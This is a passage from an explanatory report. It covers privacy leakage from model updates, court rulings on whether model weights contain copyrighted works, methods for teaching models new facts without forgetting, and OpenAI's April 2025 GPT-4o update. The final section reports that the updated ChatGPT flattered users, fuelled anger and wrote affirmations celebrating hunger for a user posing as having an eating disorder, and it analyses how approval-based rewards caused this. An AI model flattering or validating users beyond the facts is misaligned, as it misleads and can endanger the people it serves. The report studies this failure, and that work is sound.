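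The *Hubble* models leaked information that the inserted chats never stated outright. Each chat had a username and reflected a persona, such as someone's hobbies and family. Given a description of the persona and ten usernames, the model with 8 billion weights picked the right username 34% of the time for chats repeated 64 times, compared with 10% for guessing. When asked to pick the persona from the username, it did little better than chance. For the invented biographies, 16 copies were enough for nearly 100% accuracy if the questioner knew most of the other facts about the person, but accuracy was much lower if they knew only the name.

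An update can also make a model expose private details that were not in the update's training data. Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, tested this with email addresses from Enron, an American company whose internal emails the US government made public. They chose 200 employees whose addresses did not follow an obvious pattern such as firstname.lastname. They then used RL to train three models on 1,052 factual questions that contained no email addresses, rewarding correct answers.

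| Model | Addresses recalled before, out of 200 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1 | 10 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 10 | 27 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 31 | 74 |

Zhang and Mireshghallah also asked about 100 fictional employees, and the models never produced the made-up addresses assigned to them, so the models had not simply become more willing to invent addresses. RL seems to have elicited stored addresses much as it elicits mathematical skills. A developer could therefore remove every personal detail from the new training data and still make details from earlier training easier to extract.

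Ordinary release tests might miss this. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 8.78% of requests both before and after training, and the models' scores on a general-knowledge test barely changed, though with only 60 questions the test could not have detected small losses. The reported results come from the checkpoint at which each model recalled the most addresses, which makes the increase look larger than it would at a typical checkpoint. The experiment covered only one kind of private information from one company.

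*Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) describes a similar delay in fine-tuning. Some personal details could not be extracted just after the model trained on them, but became extractable after it trained on other people's details. A developer would therefore need to repeat its privacy tests after every update, including tests for details from earlier training data.

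Averages can also hide large differences between individuals. *TRAP* (2026) cites an audit of medical imaging models that used an attack to identify whose images had been in the training data. The attack barely beat chance overall, but it was almost perfect for some patients, who came disproportionately from under-represented groups.

*Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* compares four defences, none of which gave complete protection. Extra training after fine-tuning generally gave the most consistent balance between privacy and usefulness. Differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit the influence of any one example, sometimes reduced leakage more, but was unstable and could make the model worse. Wei and colleagues recommend placing sensitive text early in training and diluting it with other data. A developer who updates a model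 nightly can't put today's conversations at the start of the original training, but could remove duplicates and mix in a lot of other text.

### Does a model contain a copy?

Courts have reached different answers, partly because the parties presented different arguments and evidence.

In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on the use of books for training. In *Bartz v Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup assumed the authors were right that Anthropic's models had kept compressed copies of their books and could recite them almost word for word. He still held that the training was fair use, which under US law allows some copying without permission. The authors had not claimed that Claude gave users any infringing text, and Anthropic had filters to prevent this. Alsup did not extend fair use to the pirated books Anthropic had kept in a permanent library. Anthropic later agreed to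 settle the case for $1.5 billion, so an appeal court is unlikely to review his reasoning on memorisation.

In *Kadrey v Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria first rejected the argument that the Llama models were themselves adaptations of the authors' books, calling it "nonsensical". In 2025 he ruled for Meta on fair use, mainly because the authors had too little evidence of harm to their market. He noted expert evidence that Llama would reproduce no more than about 50 words from their books, even with prompts designed to extract the text. A separate claim, that Meta had shared pirated books while downloading them, continued after the ruling.

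The measurements by Cooper and colleagues partly support that view of the evidence. *Sandman Slim*, by the lead plaintiff, Richard Kadrey, had coverage below 0.5% in every model. But longer prompts showed that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised most of *We Were Eight Years in Power* by Coates, another plaintiff. This suggests that a limit on the length of one quotation is a poor guide to how much of a book the weights contain. It doesn't directly contradict the 50-word figure, because the researchers tested only 50 tokens at a time.

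Coates's other books gave quite different results, with coverage of 0.9% for *The Water Dancer* and zero for *The Beautiful Struggle*. Cooper and colleagues argue that such differences make memorisation unsuitable for class actions, in which many authors sue together over a common injury. That conclusion helps AI companies, and the paper discloses that co-author Mark Lemley has represented some of them in copyright cases. But the data support the conclusion, since each book needs its own test. A follow-up paper, *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026), warns that people who cite extraction research in court don't always check whether the evidence comes from a valid procedure or supports their claim.

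The photo agency Getty Images argued in the High Court in London that the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator from Stability AI, were an "infringing copy" which the company had brought into the country. Getty had dropped its claim about the training itself for jurisdictional reasons. On 4 November 2025, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected the argument about the weights. She wrote that training on the photographs changes the weights, but that the finished model "does not store any of those Copyright Works" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2025).

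This ruling did not really test memorisation. The law firm Slaughter and May's *High Court grants Getty permission to appeal* explains that Getty argued that an "infringing copy" under the statute need not contain a copy at all, not that the model contained copies of its photographs. The judge held that an infringing copy must contain one. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues recovered about a hundred near-copies of training images from an early version of Stable Diffusion, so her finding that the model contained no copies may not hold for every image it trained on.

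A week later, the Regional Court in Munich reached the opposite result in a case about song lyrics. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and composers, had sued OpenAI over nine songs. Simple questions made the chatbot reproduce large parts of the lyrics word for word, and the court held that the lyrics were present in the weights. OpenAI had argued that its models store no particular training data and only reflect what they have learned from the whole dataset. According to Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*, the probabilities of the memorised tokens were often close to 100%. Cooper and colleagues multiply together the same kind of probabilities.

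The Munich court treated both the stored lyrics and the chatbot's output as infringing copies. German law allows people to copy works to analyse them by computer, but the court held that this exception does not cover memorisation, because a copy that stays in the finished model no longer serves any analysis. It upheld GEMA's claims for an injunction, information and damages, but dismissed its claim that ChatGPT had attributed altered lyrics to the songwriters (Taylor Wessing, *Regional Court of Munich I*, 2025).

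Neither European ruling was final. OpenAI appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court in early December 2025, according to the law firm MME (2026), which thought the case could reach the Court of Justice of the European Union. Getty received permission to appeal on 16 December 2025. CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI* says Getty had until 3 February 2026 to file, and that no UK court had previously considered how the phrase "infringing copy" applies to AI models. These accounts date from the winter of 2025–26, and either appeal may have been decided since.

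If Getty wins, infringement may depend on how people access a model. Taylor Wessing (2026) points out that only the downloadable version of Stable Diffusion enters the UK, while the web version runs on servers abroad and would presumably not infringe. Cooper and colleagues see a similar problem in US law. If the weights of Llama 3.1 70B count as a copy of *Harry Potter*, every download could be an unlawful distribution of the book, whereas a company that keeps its weights private does not distribute them. They see no good policy reason to treat open models more harshly, but doubt that developers deserve blanket protection if they knowingly make memorisation more likely, for example by training on extra copies of particular books.

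## Training a model on new documents

A model can store a document and still fail to answer questions about it. This is a problem for a developer who wants a chatbot to know last week's news without looking it up. Continuing to train the finished model on last week's documents usually teaches it very little. This training works much better if a language model first rewrites each document in many ways. Either method can also damage what the model already knew.

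### Facts that work in only one direction

In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund, Tong and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about invented celebrities, such as "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne". Thirty facts gave the description first, as here, and another 30 gave the name first. Each fact was written in 30 ways that kept its original order. The researchers then asked the model about the facts in new words.

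| Order in training | Asked in the same order | Asked in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

After training on facts that put a person's name before their description, the model gave the right name no higher probability than a random name from the training data when given the description. It did no better when the researchers added other facts written in both orders or made the dataset more than ten times as large. But models can easily reverse a fact that is in the conversation instead of the weights.

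The training loss helps explain why a model can learn a fact in one direction but fail to recall it in the other. When a model trains on "Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*", the loss includes a term for predicting the title from the name before it, but none for predicting the name from the title after it. A database would store one link and use it in both directions, but in a language model these are two separate predictions, and training on one need not improve the other.

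GPT-4 seemed to have the same problem with real people. It named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parents it had named, it identified the child only 33% of the time. Berglund and colleagues are cautious about this result because they didn't know what was in GPT-4's training data. The web probably has many more sentences that start with Tom Cruise than with his mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer.

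The failure depends on the training method. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that on one reversal test Llama scored 0%, while GLM, which learns to fill gaps using the text on both sides, scored about 80%. A modified form of fine-tuning raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on every text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact. The sentence about Hawthorne would become "*Abyssal Melodies* composed Uriah Hawthorne", which is bad English but trains the model to predict the composer from the title. With the same amount of computing, their models did far better on reversal tests than models trained only forwards.

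### Unfamiliar facts and false answers

Training on new facts can also make a model worse at recalling old ones. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this with Google's PaLM 2-S in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*. They asked the model each question 170 times and counted a fact as unknown if it never answered correctly, which happened for 36% of the questions. They then fine-tuned the model on sets with different shares of unknown facts and tested it on other questions.

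The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the ones it already partly knew. As it learned them, it gave more false answers to the test questions. The researchers fitted a simple formula to its accuracy on these questions:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model now answers correctly, and U is the same share for unknown facts. If half the training set is unknown, the model might early on have learned 90% of the known half and 10% of the unknown half, so K is 0.45, U is 0.05, and accuracy is 39.8%. Once the model has learned everything, K and U are both 0.5 and accuracy falls to 36.4%.

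The damage was much greater when every training example was unknown to the model. After a few passes through the data, the model still answered 95.6% of the test questions it had originally answered reliably. After 50 passes, it answered only 55.8%. Training on facts it had originally got right some of the time gave figures of 98.4% and 97.5%.

Gekhman and colleagues suggest stopping the training early or removing the unknown facts from the training data. Both remedies reduce false answers by keeping the model from learning the new facts, so neither helps a developer who wants to teach the model last week's news.

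*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites other researchers who suggest that such hallucinations may occur because learning a new fact makes the words of the answer more likely even in unrelated contexts. A model that has just learned that Benedict is in Hubbard County may start placing other towns there too. Some of the experiments with rewritten documents suggest that training on more varied text may limit this.

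### Rewriting each document many times

Language models need far more text than people do. *Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024) notes that a 13-year-old has learned from fewer than 100 million tokens, while open models train on about 15 trillion, at least 150,000 times as many. Well-known facts appear on the web in thousands of wordings, but a new fact may appear only once in last week's documents.

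Yang and colleagues therefore used a language model to produce the missing variety. In their method, EntiGraph, GPT-4 first lists the people, places and ideas in a document. Then, with the document in its prompt, it writes about how each pair or group of three is related. They applied EntiGraph to 265 articles and short books, turning 1.3 million tokens into 455 million. They then trained Llama 3 8B on the generated text, mixed with some general text, and asked it 4,609 multiple-choice questions without showing it the documents.

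Training on text generated by EntiGraph raised the model's accuracy from 39.5% to 56.2%, where guessing would give 25%. Training on the original documents made the model slightly worse. Simple paraphrases helped, but the researchers stopped at 38 million tokens because the benefit was growing too slowly. Each doubling of the EntiGraph text added roughly the same number of points, up to the full 455 million tokens.

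This much training can be done overnight. Two passes over 455 million tokens with a model of 8 billion weights take about 4.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, or about 98 chip-hours at the A100 speed assumed earlier. That costs around $150, excluding the general text and the use of GPT-4 to generate the 455 million tokens.

After further training to follow instructions, the model could also summarise the articles from memory. When asked for longer summaries, it included more of the important points and made only slightly more false claims. A model trained on the original documents made many more false claims and added few important points.

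In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (2025), Lin, Berges and colleagues had the model propose study strategies for each document, such as making a timeline, inventing a quiz or finding an analogy, and then write new training text with each one. They compared this with simpler methods on Llama 3.1 8B, using obscure Wikipedia questions and questions about company finances.

| Training | Wikipedia questions | Finance questions |
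|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 6.0% |
| Original documents, repeated | 15.9% | 10.5% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% | 17.6% |
| Invented questions and answers | 47.9% | 17.2% |
| Active Reading, general version | 63.3% | 26.8% |

Each of the three rewriting methods produced about 4 billion words, so the amount of text doesn't explain why Active Reading did best. The researchers suggest its text was more varied. They later applied the method to all 6 million Wikipedia articles and trained a model on a trillion tokens of rewritten text. That model, with 8 billion weights, answered factual questions better than Llama 3.1 with 405 billion. It also improved on a general set of factual questions, so teaching a model many new facts doesn't have to increase its false answers overall.

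### From a stored sentence to usable knowledge

Suppose a local news report says near the top that Ines Moller is the new harbour master of Velby, and further down that Velby's harbour master issues the ferry permits. The names are invented, so no model could have learned these facts beforehand. We can use four questions to test what training on the report achieved.

| Question | Training text that would help |
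|---|---|
| Complete: "Ines Moller is the new harbour master of..." | The original sentence |
| What is Ines Moller's job? | Paraphrases that start with her name |
| Who is Velby's harbour master? | A version that starts with the job |
| Who issues ferry permits in Velby? | A text that connects her with the permits |

A model that can answer only the first question has memorised a sentence. Training it on paraphrases should help it answer the second, but in the experiments by Berglund and colleagues, 30 paraphrases in the same order did not improve answers to reversed questions like the third. The fourth also requires an inference. GPT-4 can easily make that inference when the report is in its prompt, and write "Ferry operators in Velby now apply to Ines Moller for their permits". A model trained on this sentence can answer the fourth question.

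It isn't clear that the trained model has generalised in this case, because GPT-4 wrote the answer into the training text and the trained model may have memorised GPT-4's inferences. Yang and colleagues built a mathematical model of EntiGraph on that assumption, with a learner that memorises every link it reads and never infers a new one. If a document states links from A to B, B to C and C to D, the learner starts with three links. EntiGraph can add the links from A to C, B to D and A to D, which makes six, the maximum. The formula from this mathematical model closely matched how the real scores grew, so the scores alone don't show that the trained model reasons with its new facts.

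One example suggests that it may do more. EntiGraph never generates text about two articles together, yet the trained model could compare the same journalist's views on American dentistry and on the film *Fight Club*. Stronger evidence would come from testing the model on many questions that require combining facts no training text had combined. Users with unexpected questions need a model that can combine facts itself, though this hardly matters for a simple question such as where to send a permit application.

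### A model that learns to write study notes

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, trained a model to write better notes for its own training. In their system, SEAL, the model reads a passage and lists its implications. The training program uses LoRA to fine-tune a copy of the model on the passage and the notes, then quizzes the copy without showing it the passage. The model writes five sets of notes for each of 50 passages, and the program trains the model to write notes more like the set whose copy scored best. The researchers ran two rounds of this training.

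One study tested Qwen2.5-7B on new passages from SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions. In the last column of the table, the model trained on 200 passages together and then answered all 974 questions about them.

| Training text | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Passage only | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the model's ordinary notes | 39.7% | 41.0% |
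| Passage and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and notes by SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

With 200 passages, most of the improvement over training on the passages alone came from simply adding notes. Learning to write better notes added another 2.8 points. With single passages, this learning made the small model's notes about as useful as those of GPT-4.1, a far larger model.

The reward requires a quiz for every passage used to train the note-writing, and last week's documents don't come with one. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own questions while it still has the document in view. The method is also slow. Each set of notes takes 30 to 45 seconds to test, so testing a round of 250 sets in sequence would take two to three hours. But once the model has learned to write good notes, it can write them for new documents without further quizzes.

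When SEAL updated the same model on one passage after another, its scores on the earlier passages gradually fell.

### Why new training erases old knowledge

A tiny model with two weights, w₁ and w₂, shows how this happens. It answers a question by multiplying each weight by a number that describes the question and adding the results. An output of 1 means yes and −1 means no.

The weights start at (1, 0). An old question has the description (1, 0), so the output is 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1, which is correct. A new question has the description (0.8, 0.6), and its output is 0.8, but the correct answer is −1. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the matching number in the new question's description until the output is −1, which leaves the weights at (−0.44, −1.08). The output for the old question has now fallen from 1 to −0.44, which is wrong.

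The weights (1, −3) would have produced both answers, giving 1 for the old question and 0.8 − 1.8 = −1 for the new one. Training on the new question alone missed this solution because nothing in the loss depended on the old answer. If the new question's description had been (0, 1), training would have changed only w₂ and the old answer would have stayed the same. Forgetting therefore depends on how much the old and new tasks share weights.

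### Replaying old data and penalising change

The simplest countermeasure is replay, which mixes old training data with the new. In the two-weight example, alternating training between the two questions brings the weights to (1, −3), where both answers are right.

Lin and colleagues saw a similar effect in their Active Reading experiments. When they raised the learning rate so that the model could absorb many more documents, it lost some earlier abilities. They then kept the training on one group of target documents fixed at 5,000 steps and added more and more steps on old data and other Wikipedia articles. In the longest run, of 200,000 steps, the target documents made up 2.5% of the training and old data made up nearly half. The model regained its earlier abilities and its recall of the target documents, which had fallen when the researchers first added other articles.

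In that run, the model trained on 39 times as much other text as target text. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025), by many of the same researchers, argues that replay becomes impractical as a model gains experience, because the amount to rehearse keeps growing. A developer must also decide which earlier stages of training to replay.

A penalty on change avoids keeping the old data. Elastic weight consolidation, from 2017, adds a term to the loss for each weight:

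penalty = importance × (new weight − old weight)²

A weight's importance measures how strongly the old task depends on it. In the example, the old question depends only on w₁. A strong penalty holds w₁ near 1 and lets w₂ move freely, so training again ends near (1, −3). But in a large model almost every weight matters a little to something, and a penalty strong enough to protect everything also stops the model from learning. LoRA has the same trade-off, as it tends to forget less than full fine-tuning but also to learn less.

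### Changing only a few weights

Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues looked for weights that the new facts need and that little else uses. In a model with 1.3 billion weights, they replaced part of one layer with a table of a million memory slots. Each token reads only a few slots, and during an update the training program changes only the 500 that score highest on this measure:

score = share of this batch's reads × log [ ÷ (background batches that use the slot + 1) ]

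The researchers used 1,000 batches of ordinary web text as the background, where a batch is the group of examples in one training step. Suppose a slot receives 1% of the reads for a new fact, but every background batch also uses it. Its score is 0.01 × log(1001/1001) = 0, so training doesn't change it. Another slot receives 0.5% of the reads, but only four background batches use it. Its score is 0.005 × log(1001/5), or about 0.026, which makes it a good place to store the fact.

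The researchers taught the model 1,000 trivia facts, one after another, and then measured how much its score had dropped on NaturalQuestions, a general set of factual questions.

| Method | Drop on NaturalQuestions |
|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 89% |
| LoRA | 71% |
| Selected memory slots | 11% |

The new method learned the trivia at least as well as the others and forgot less, partly because of how it chose which slots to update. When the researchers updated the same number of slots but chose the most-read ones, the model learned about as much but forgot more. They also used the optimiser (the rule for turning gradients into weight changes) that best suited each method, which further reduced forgetting for the memory slots.

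Most finished models have no such slots. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds them after training and again reports little forgetting. With full fine-tuning, by contrast, the models learned little and became much worse at school mathematics.

### Staying close to the old model

The method of training also affects how much a model forgets. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, using fine-tuning in some runs and RL in others. They tried dozens of settings and compared models that did equally well on the new task. The RL models scored nearly as well as before on unrelated tests, while the fine-tuned models scored much worse, especially after training on mathematics, where even small gains came with a sharp drop on those tests.

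Shenfeld and colleagues found that forgetting depended on how far the model's answers to the new task had moved from its old ones. They measured this distance with the KL divergence:

distance = average of log (old probability ÷ new probability)

The average is over the old model's answers. If a question has two equally correct answers, "12" and "twelve", RL rewards both, while fine-tuning examples might always use "twelve".

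| Model | "12" | "twelve" | Wrong answers | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 10% | 40% | 0 |
| After RL | 82.5% | 16.5% | 1% | 1.2 |
| After fine-tuning | 1% | 98% | 1% | 3.2 |

Both trained models are right 99% of the time, but the fine-tuned one no longer answers in its usual way. RL trains on answers that the model already gives, so it tends to find a solution close to the old model. These runs included no explicit penalty for distance from the old model.

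In the language models, a curve based on this distance explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. It explained 96% in a small image network that learned to tell odd digits from even ones and was tested on recognising clothes. For this network, the researchers could also calculate which correct labels were closest to its existing answers, and fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL. A developer who prefers fine-tuning can therefore reduce forgetting by choosing correct examples that resemble the model's own answers.

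The size of the weight changes and the number of weights changed did not reliably predict forgetting. The success of the memory slots does not necessarily contradict this, because that method also depended on choosing the right slots.

Last week's news is a harder case than mathematics. The old model gives the new facts almost no probability, so RL has no correct answers to reward, and any model that has learned them must differ somewhat from the old one. Having the model write its own study notes, as SEAL does, might at least keep the wording close to its usual output, though Shenfeld and colleagues did not test this.

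### Fast and slow parts

The other methods adapt ordinary language models, but *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different design, in which parts of the network keep learning at different speeds while people use it. The paper describes an ordinary language model as having only two speeds. The model's attention layers respond to every new token but retain nothing after the conversation, while its stored knowledge never changes after training.

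The Hope model has a chain of blocks that update at different rates. Each block adds up its gradients over a fixed number of tokens and then updates its weights once. If a fast block updates every 100 tokens and a slow one every 10,000, a text of 10,000 tokens changes the fast block 100 times and the slow block once. When new text overwrites something in the fast block, the slow block may still hold it. The slow block also helps set the fast block's starting weights, so the lost knowledge can return.

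In one test, models learned to translate Manchu and then Kalamang, two languages with few speakers. A version with three speeds remembered almost as much as if it had learned each language separately, while an ordinary model relying on its context forgot most of the first language.

Bing Liu of the University of Illinois Chicago, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the idea was not new and probably just made a model "forget a little bit less". Google's tests did not cover learning new skills in real-world settings, and the Hope models had at most 1.3 billion weights. Behrouz himself doubted that the design would be enough to solve the problem.

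### Do the weights need to change?

A chatbot with search tools can already discuss last week's news without being trained on it. Some researchers think that longer contexts and better notes will eventually make most weight updates unnecessary.

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, argued in June 2025 that the lack of continual learning was a "huge huge problem" that would not be solved within a few years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with him several months later. But in August 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said the company had some evidence that the problem was easier than it seemed. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

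In January 2026, the publication Transformer also reported views from outside the big companies. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI thought further scaling would produce something indistinguishable from human learning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that AI would transform the world even without continual learning. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, expected that solving continual learning would take a few more big papers.

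Patel gives a fuller argument in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, which was online by June 2026. He first sets out the case for relying on context. A new employee may take six months to become useful, but a model whose context window could hold those six months could learn the job without changing its weights. An employee who reads, hears and writes 30,000 tokens a day would get through 3.75 million in six months (about 125 working days), roughly two to four times what the largest context windows held in early 2026.

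Patel replies that a context can't keep growing as a model learns from more users. A long context does take a lot of memory. In a standard set-up, Llama 3.1 8B stores about 131 kilobytes for each token in its context, so 3.75 million tokens would take about 490 gigabytes, roughly 30 times as much as the weights. Each user's context would need that much memory, whereas all users can share the weights. Patel also argues that compressing experience into weights helps a model to generalise, and that a model gets its most valuable information only after release, when people give it real work. He estimates that companies spend 30% to 50% of their computing on answering users and learn almost nothing from it.

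Memory is less of an obstacle if the model keeps short notes and retrieves only what it needs. The harder question is whether it can use a very long context well. Amodei told Patel that quality may fall when a company trains a model on short contexts and then serves it with long ones. Patel takes this as a hint that skills learned on short tasks don't always carry over to long ones, though he admits he may be reading too much into it.

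Some evidence comes from experiments that give a model the same material in both ways. The trained models in this table saw only rewritten versions of the documents and had to answer from memory.

| Material | Neither | Trained on rewritten documents | Documents in context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles and short books (Yang and colleagues) | 39.5% | 56.2% | 60.4% |
| Wikipedia (Lin, Berges and colleagues) | 7.4% | 66.3% | 65.9% |
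| Company finances (Lin, Berges and colleagues) | 6.0% | 26.8% | 44.4% |

The Wikipedia figure for training comes from a version of Active Reading tailored to the type of test. The tie is also partly due to the small model's limited reading ability, since Llama 3.1 70B scored 90.6% with the same documents in context. On the finance questions, many of which require calculation or reasoning, putting the documents in context worked much better than training on them. So for facts, putting documents in context usually works at least as well as training, and it avoids the risk of forgetting.

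For skills, by contrast, the evidence leans towards training the model rather than putting material in context. Zweiger and colleagues tested a small Llama model on visual puzzles, each with a few solved examples. With the examples in context, it solved none. When they used SEAL to choose how to train the model on the examples, 72.5% of attempts succeeded. But the test had only eight puzzles, which the researchers had selected because the model could solve them with the right training. In the earlier experiments by Dong and colleagues and by Fallah and colleagues, small models also did better after training than with notes or examples in context.

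A developer can also combine training with search. When Yang and colleagues gave their trained model a search tool for the same articles and books, it scored 62.6%, compared with 60.4% for the original model with search. Search alone had added 20.9 points to the original model's score, and training on 455 million tokens of rewritten text added another 2.2.

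## The ChatGPT update of April 2025

Further training can change a chatbot's manner as well as its knowledge. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and users found that it had started to flatter them. This behaviour is called sycophancy, which means praising users, agreeing with them or taking their side more than the facts justify. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published a fairly detailed account of how it had trained and tested the model.

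### From rollout to rollback

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained almost at once. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. More worryingly, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a user who pretended to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them. OpenAI itself listed validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions among the update's faults.

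By Sunday 27 April the company had decided that the model's behaviour was not acceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

### How OpenAI built the update

OpenAI had made several major updates to GPT-4o since May 2024. For each one, it fine-tunes a base model on examples of good answers and then applies reinforcement learning. It tests many small changes to this process separately, then combines the promising ones in a single model. In April these included changes to how the model used memory, fresher data, and a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

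OpenAI added the new reward to others for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. It has not published how much each reward counts, but an invented example shows why the balance matters. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan, and the model can give a frank answer or a flattering one.

| | Main reward | User approval | Total if they count for 0.8 and 0.2 | Total if they count for 0.6 and 0.4 |
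|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank answer | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Flattering answer | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

The frank answer scores higher on the main reward in both cases. But when user approval counts for 0.4 of the total, the flattering answer scores higher overall, so training makes flattery more common.

The same example shows how two changes can look harmless separately and cause trouble together. The two answers tie when user approval counts for about 0.29 of the total. Suppose its share is 0.20 and each of two proposed changes would add 0.05. With either change alone, the frank answer still wins by 0.70 to 0.675, but with both, user approval counts for 0.30 and the flattering answer wins by 0.69 to 0.68.

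A developer can't test every combination of changes, because ten changes that can each be included or left out give 1,024 possible models. OpenAI tested the combined model before releasing it, but none of its tests was designed to measure flattery.

### What each check measured

**Offline tests** run the model on fixed sets of prompts. OpenAI's tests covered mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. The release process had no test for sycophancy, although OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged it. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but the release process did not yet include this work. Its competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries,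 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

OpenAI's safety tests that could block a release mostly checked for direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested answers on subjects such as suicide and health. But a person who wants praise for a bad plan is not malicious, and praising the plan does not break a rule about forbidden content. OpenAI tested for some other kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception, but mainly to track progress over time.

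Expert testers also talked to the model and judged whether its replies felt right, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check". Some said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI says that the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a clearer warning from the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. Their sources say the team found the model too eager to validate users and keep them talking, and set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

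The last check was an A/B test with a small number of users, which measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. The new version, known inside the company as HH, did better than the other candidates. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily.

The A/B test could not independently check the new reward, because both used thumbs ratings. If training had taught the model to win approval by flattering people, that would have looked like an improvement in the test. An average can also hide strong dislike among some users, and compliments that please someone at first may annoy them after a few days.

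OpenAI therefore had to weigh good metrics against the doubts of some experienced testers. It released the model because users had responded positively, and later called this the wrong decision. Simon Willison (2025), in a blog post also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, considered the decision the company's biggest mistake.

### Known and suspected causes

OpenAI established that the updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, that its training included the new reward, and that the release process had no test for sycophancy. It was much less certain about the cause. Its "early assessment" was that the separate changes may each have contributed. It believed that together they had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence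 that memory did so generally.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries state the cause more firmly. They report that teams at OpenAI examined what went into HH and found that training had given too much weight to conversations users liked. OpenAI could test this by training otherwise identical models with and without the new reward and comparing how much they flatter people, but it has not published such a comparison.

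It isn't clear how new this use of feedback was. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes learning from thumbs ratings as part of its normal method. Its fuller account three days later says this update introduced them as an additional reward. OpenAI may previously have used the ratings in some other way. Willison was surprised that the ratings seemed to be influencing the model like this for the first time, since OpenAI had been collecting them for a couple of years.

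The version OpenAI restored, called GG, suggests that the new reward based on thumbs ratings was not the only cause of the sycophancy. GG dated from late March, so if OpenAI introduced the reward in April, GG was trained without it. Yet OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and these included GG. The reward may therefore have made an existing problem worse.

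Experiments with open models also suggest that user approval may not be the only source of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three models, using three tests. After fine-tuning on example answers, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they would show after training on preferences between answers. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The study did not include GPT-4o or a reward from live users. But OpenAI repeats the fine-tuning stage for each major update, so the example answers could also have contributed to the sycophancy in April.

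People also don't always prefer more flattery. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,500 people made choices such as how to invest money or how much to give away. Before choosing, some talked to an ordinary chatbot and others to one instructed to be more sycophantic. People found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weak evidence that they were less willing to use it again.

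That chatbot was far more sycophantic than typical commercial models, and people may want a different manner when they discuss their own lives. Users may like a little flattery but dislike a lot of it. A reward based on their approval would then push a model towards the amount they like best, which may still be more than is good for them.

### What OpenAI promised and did

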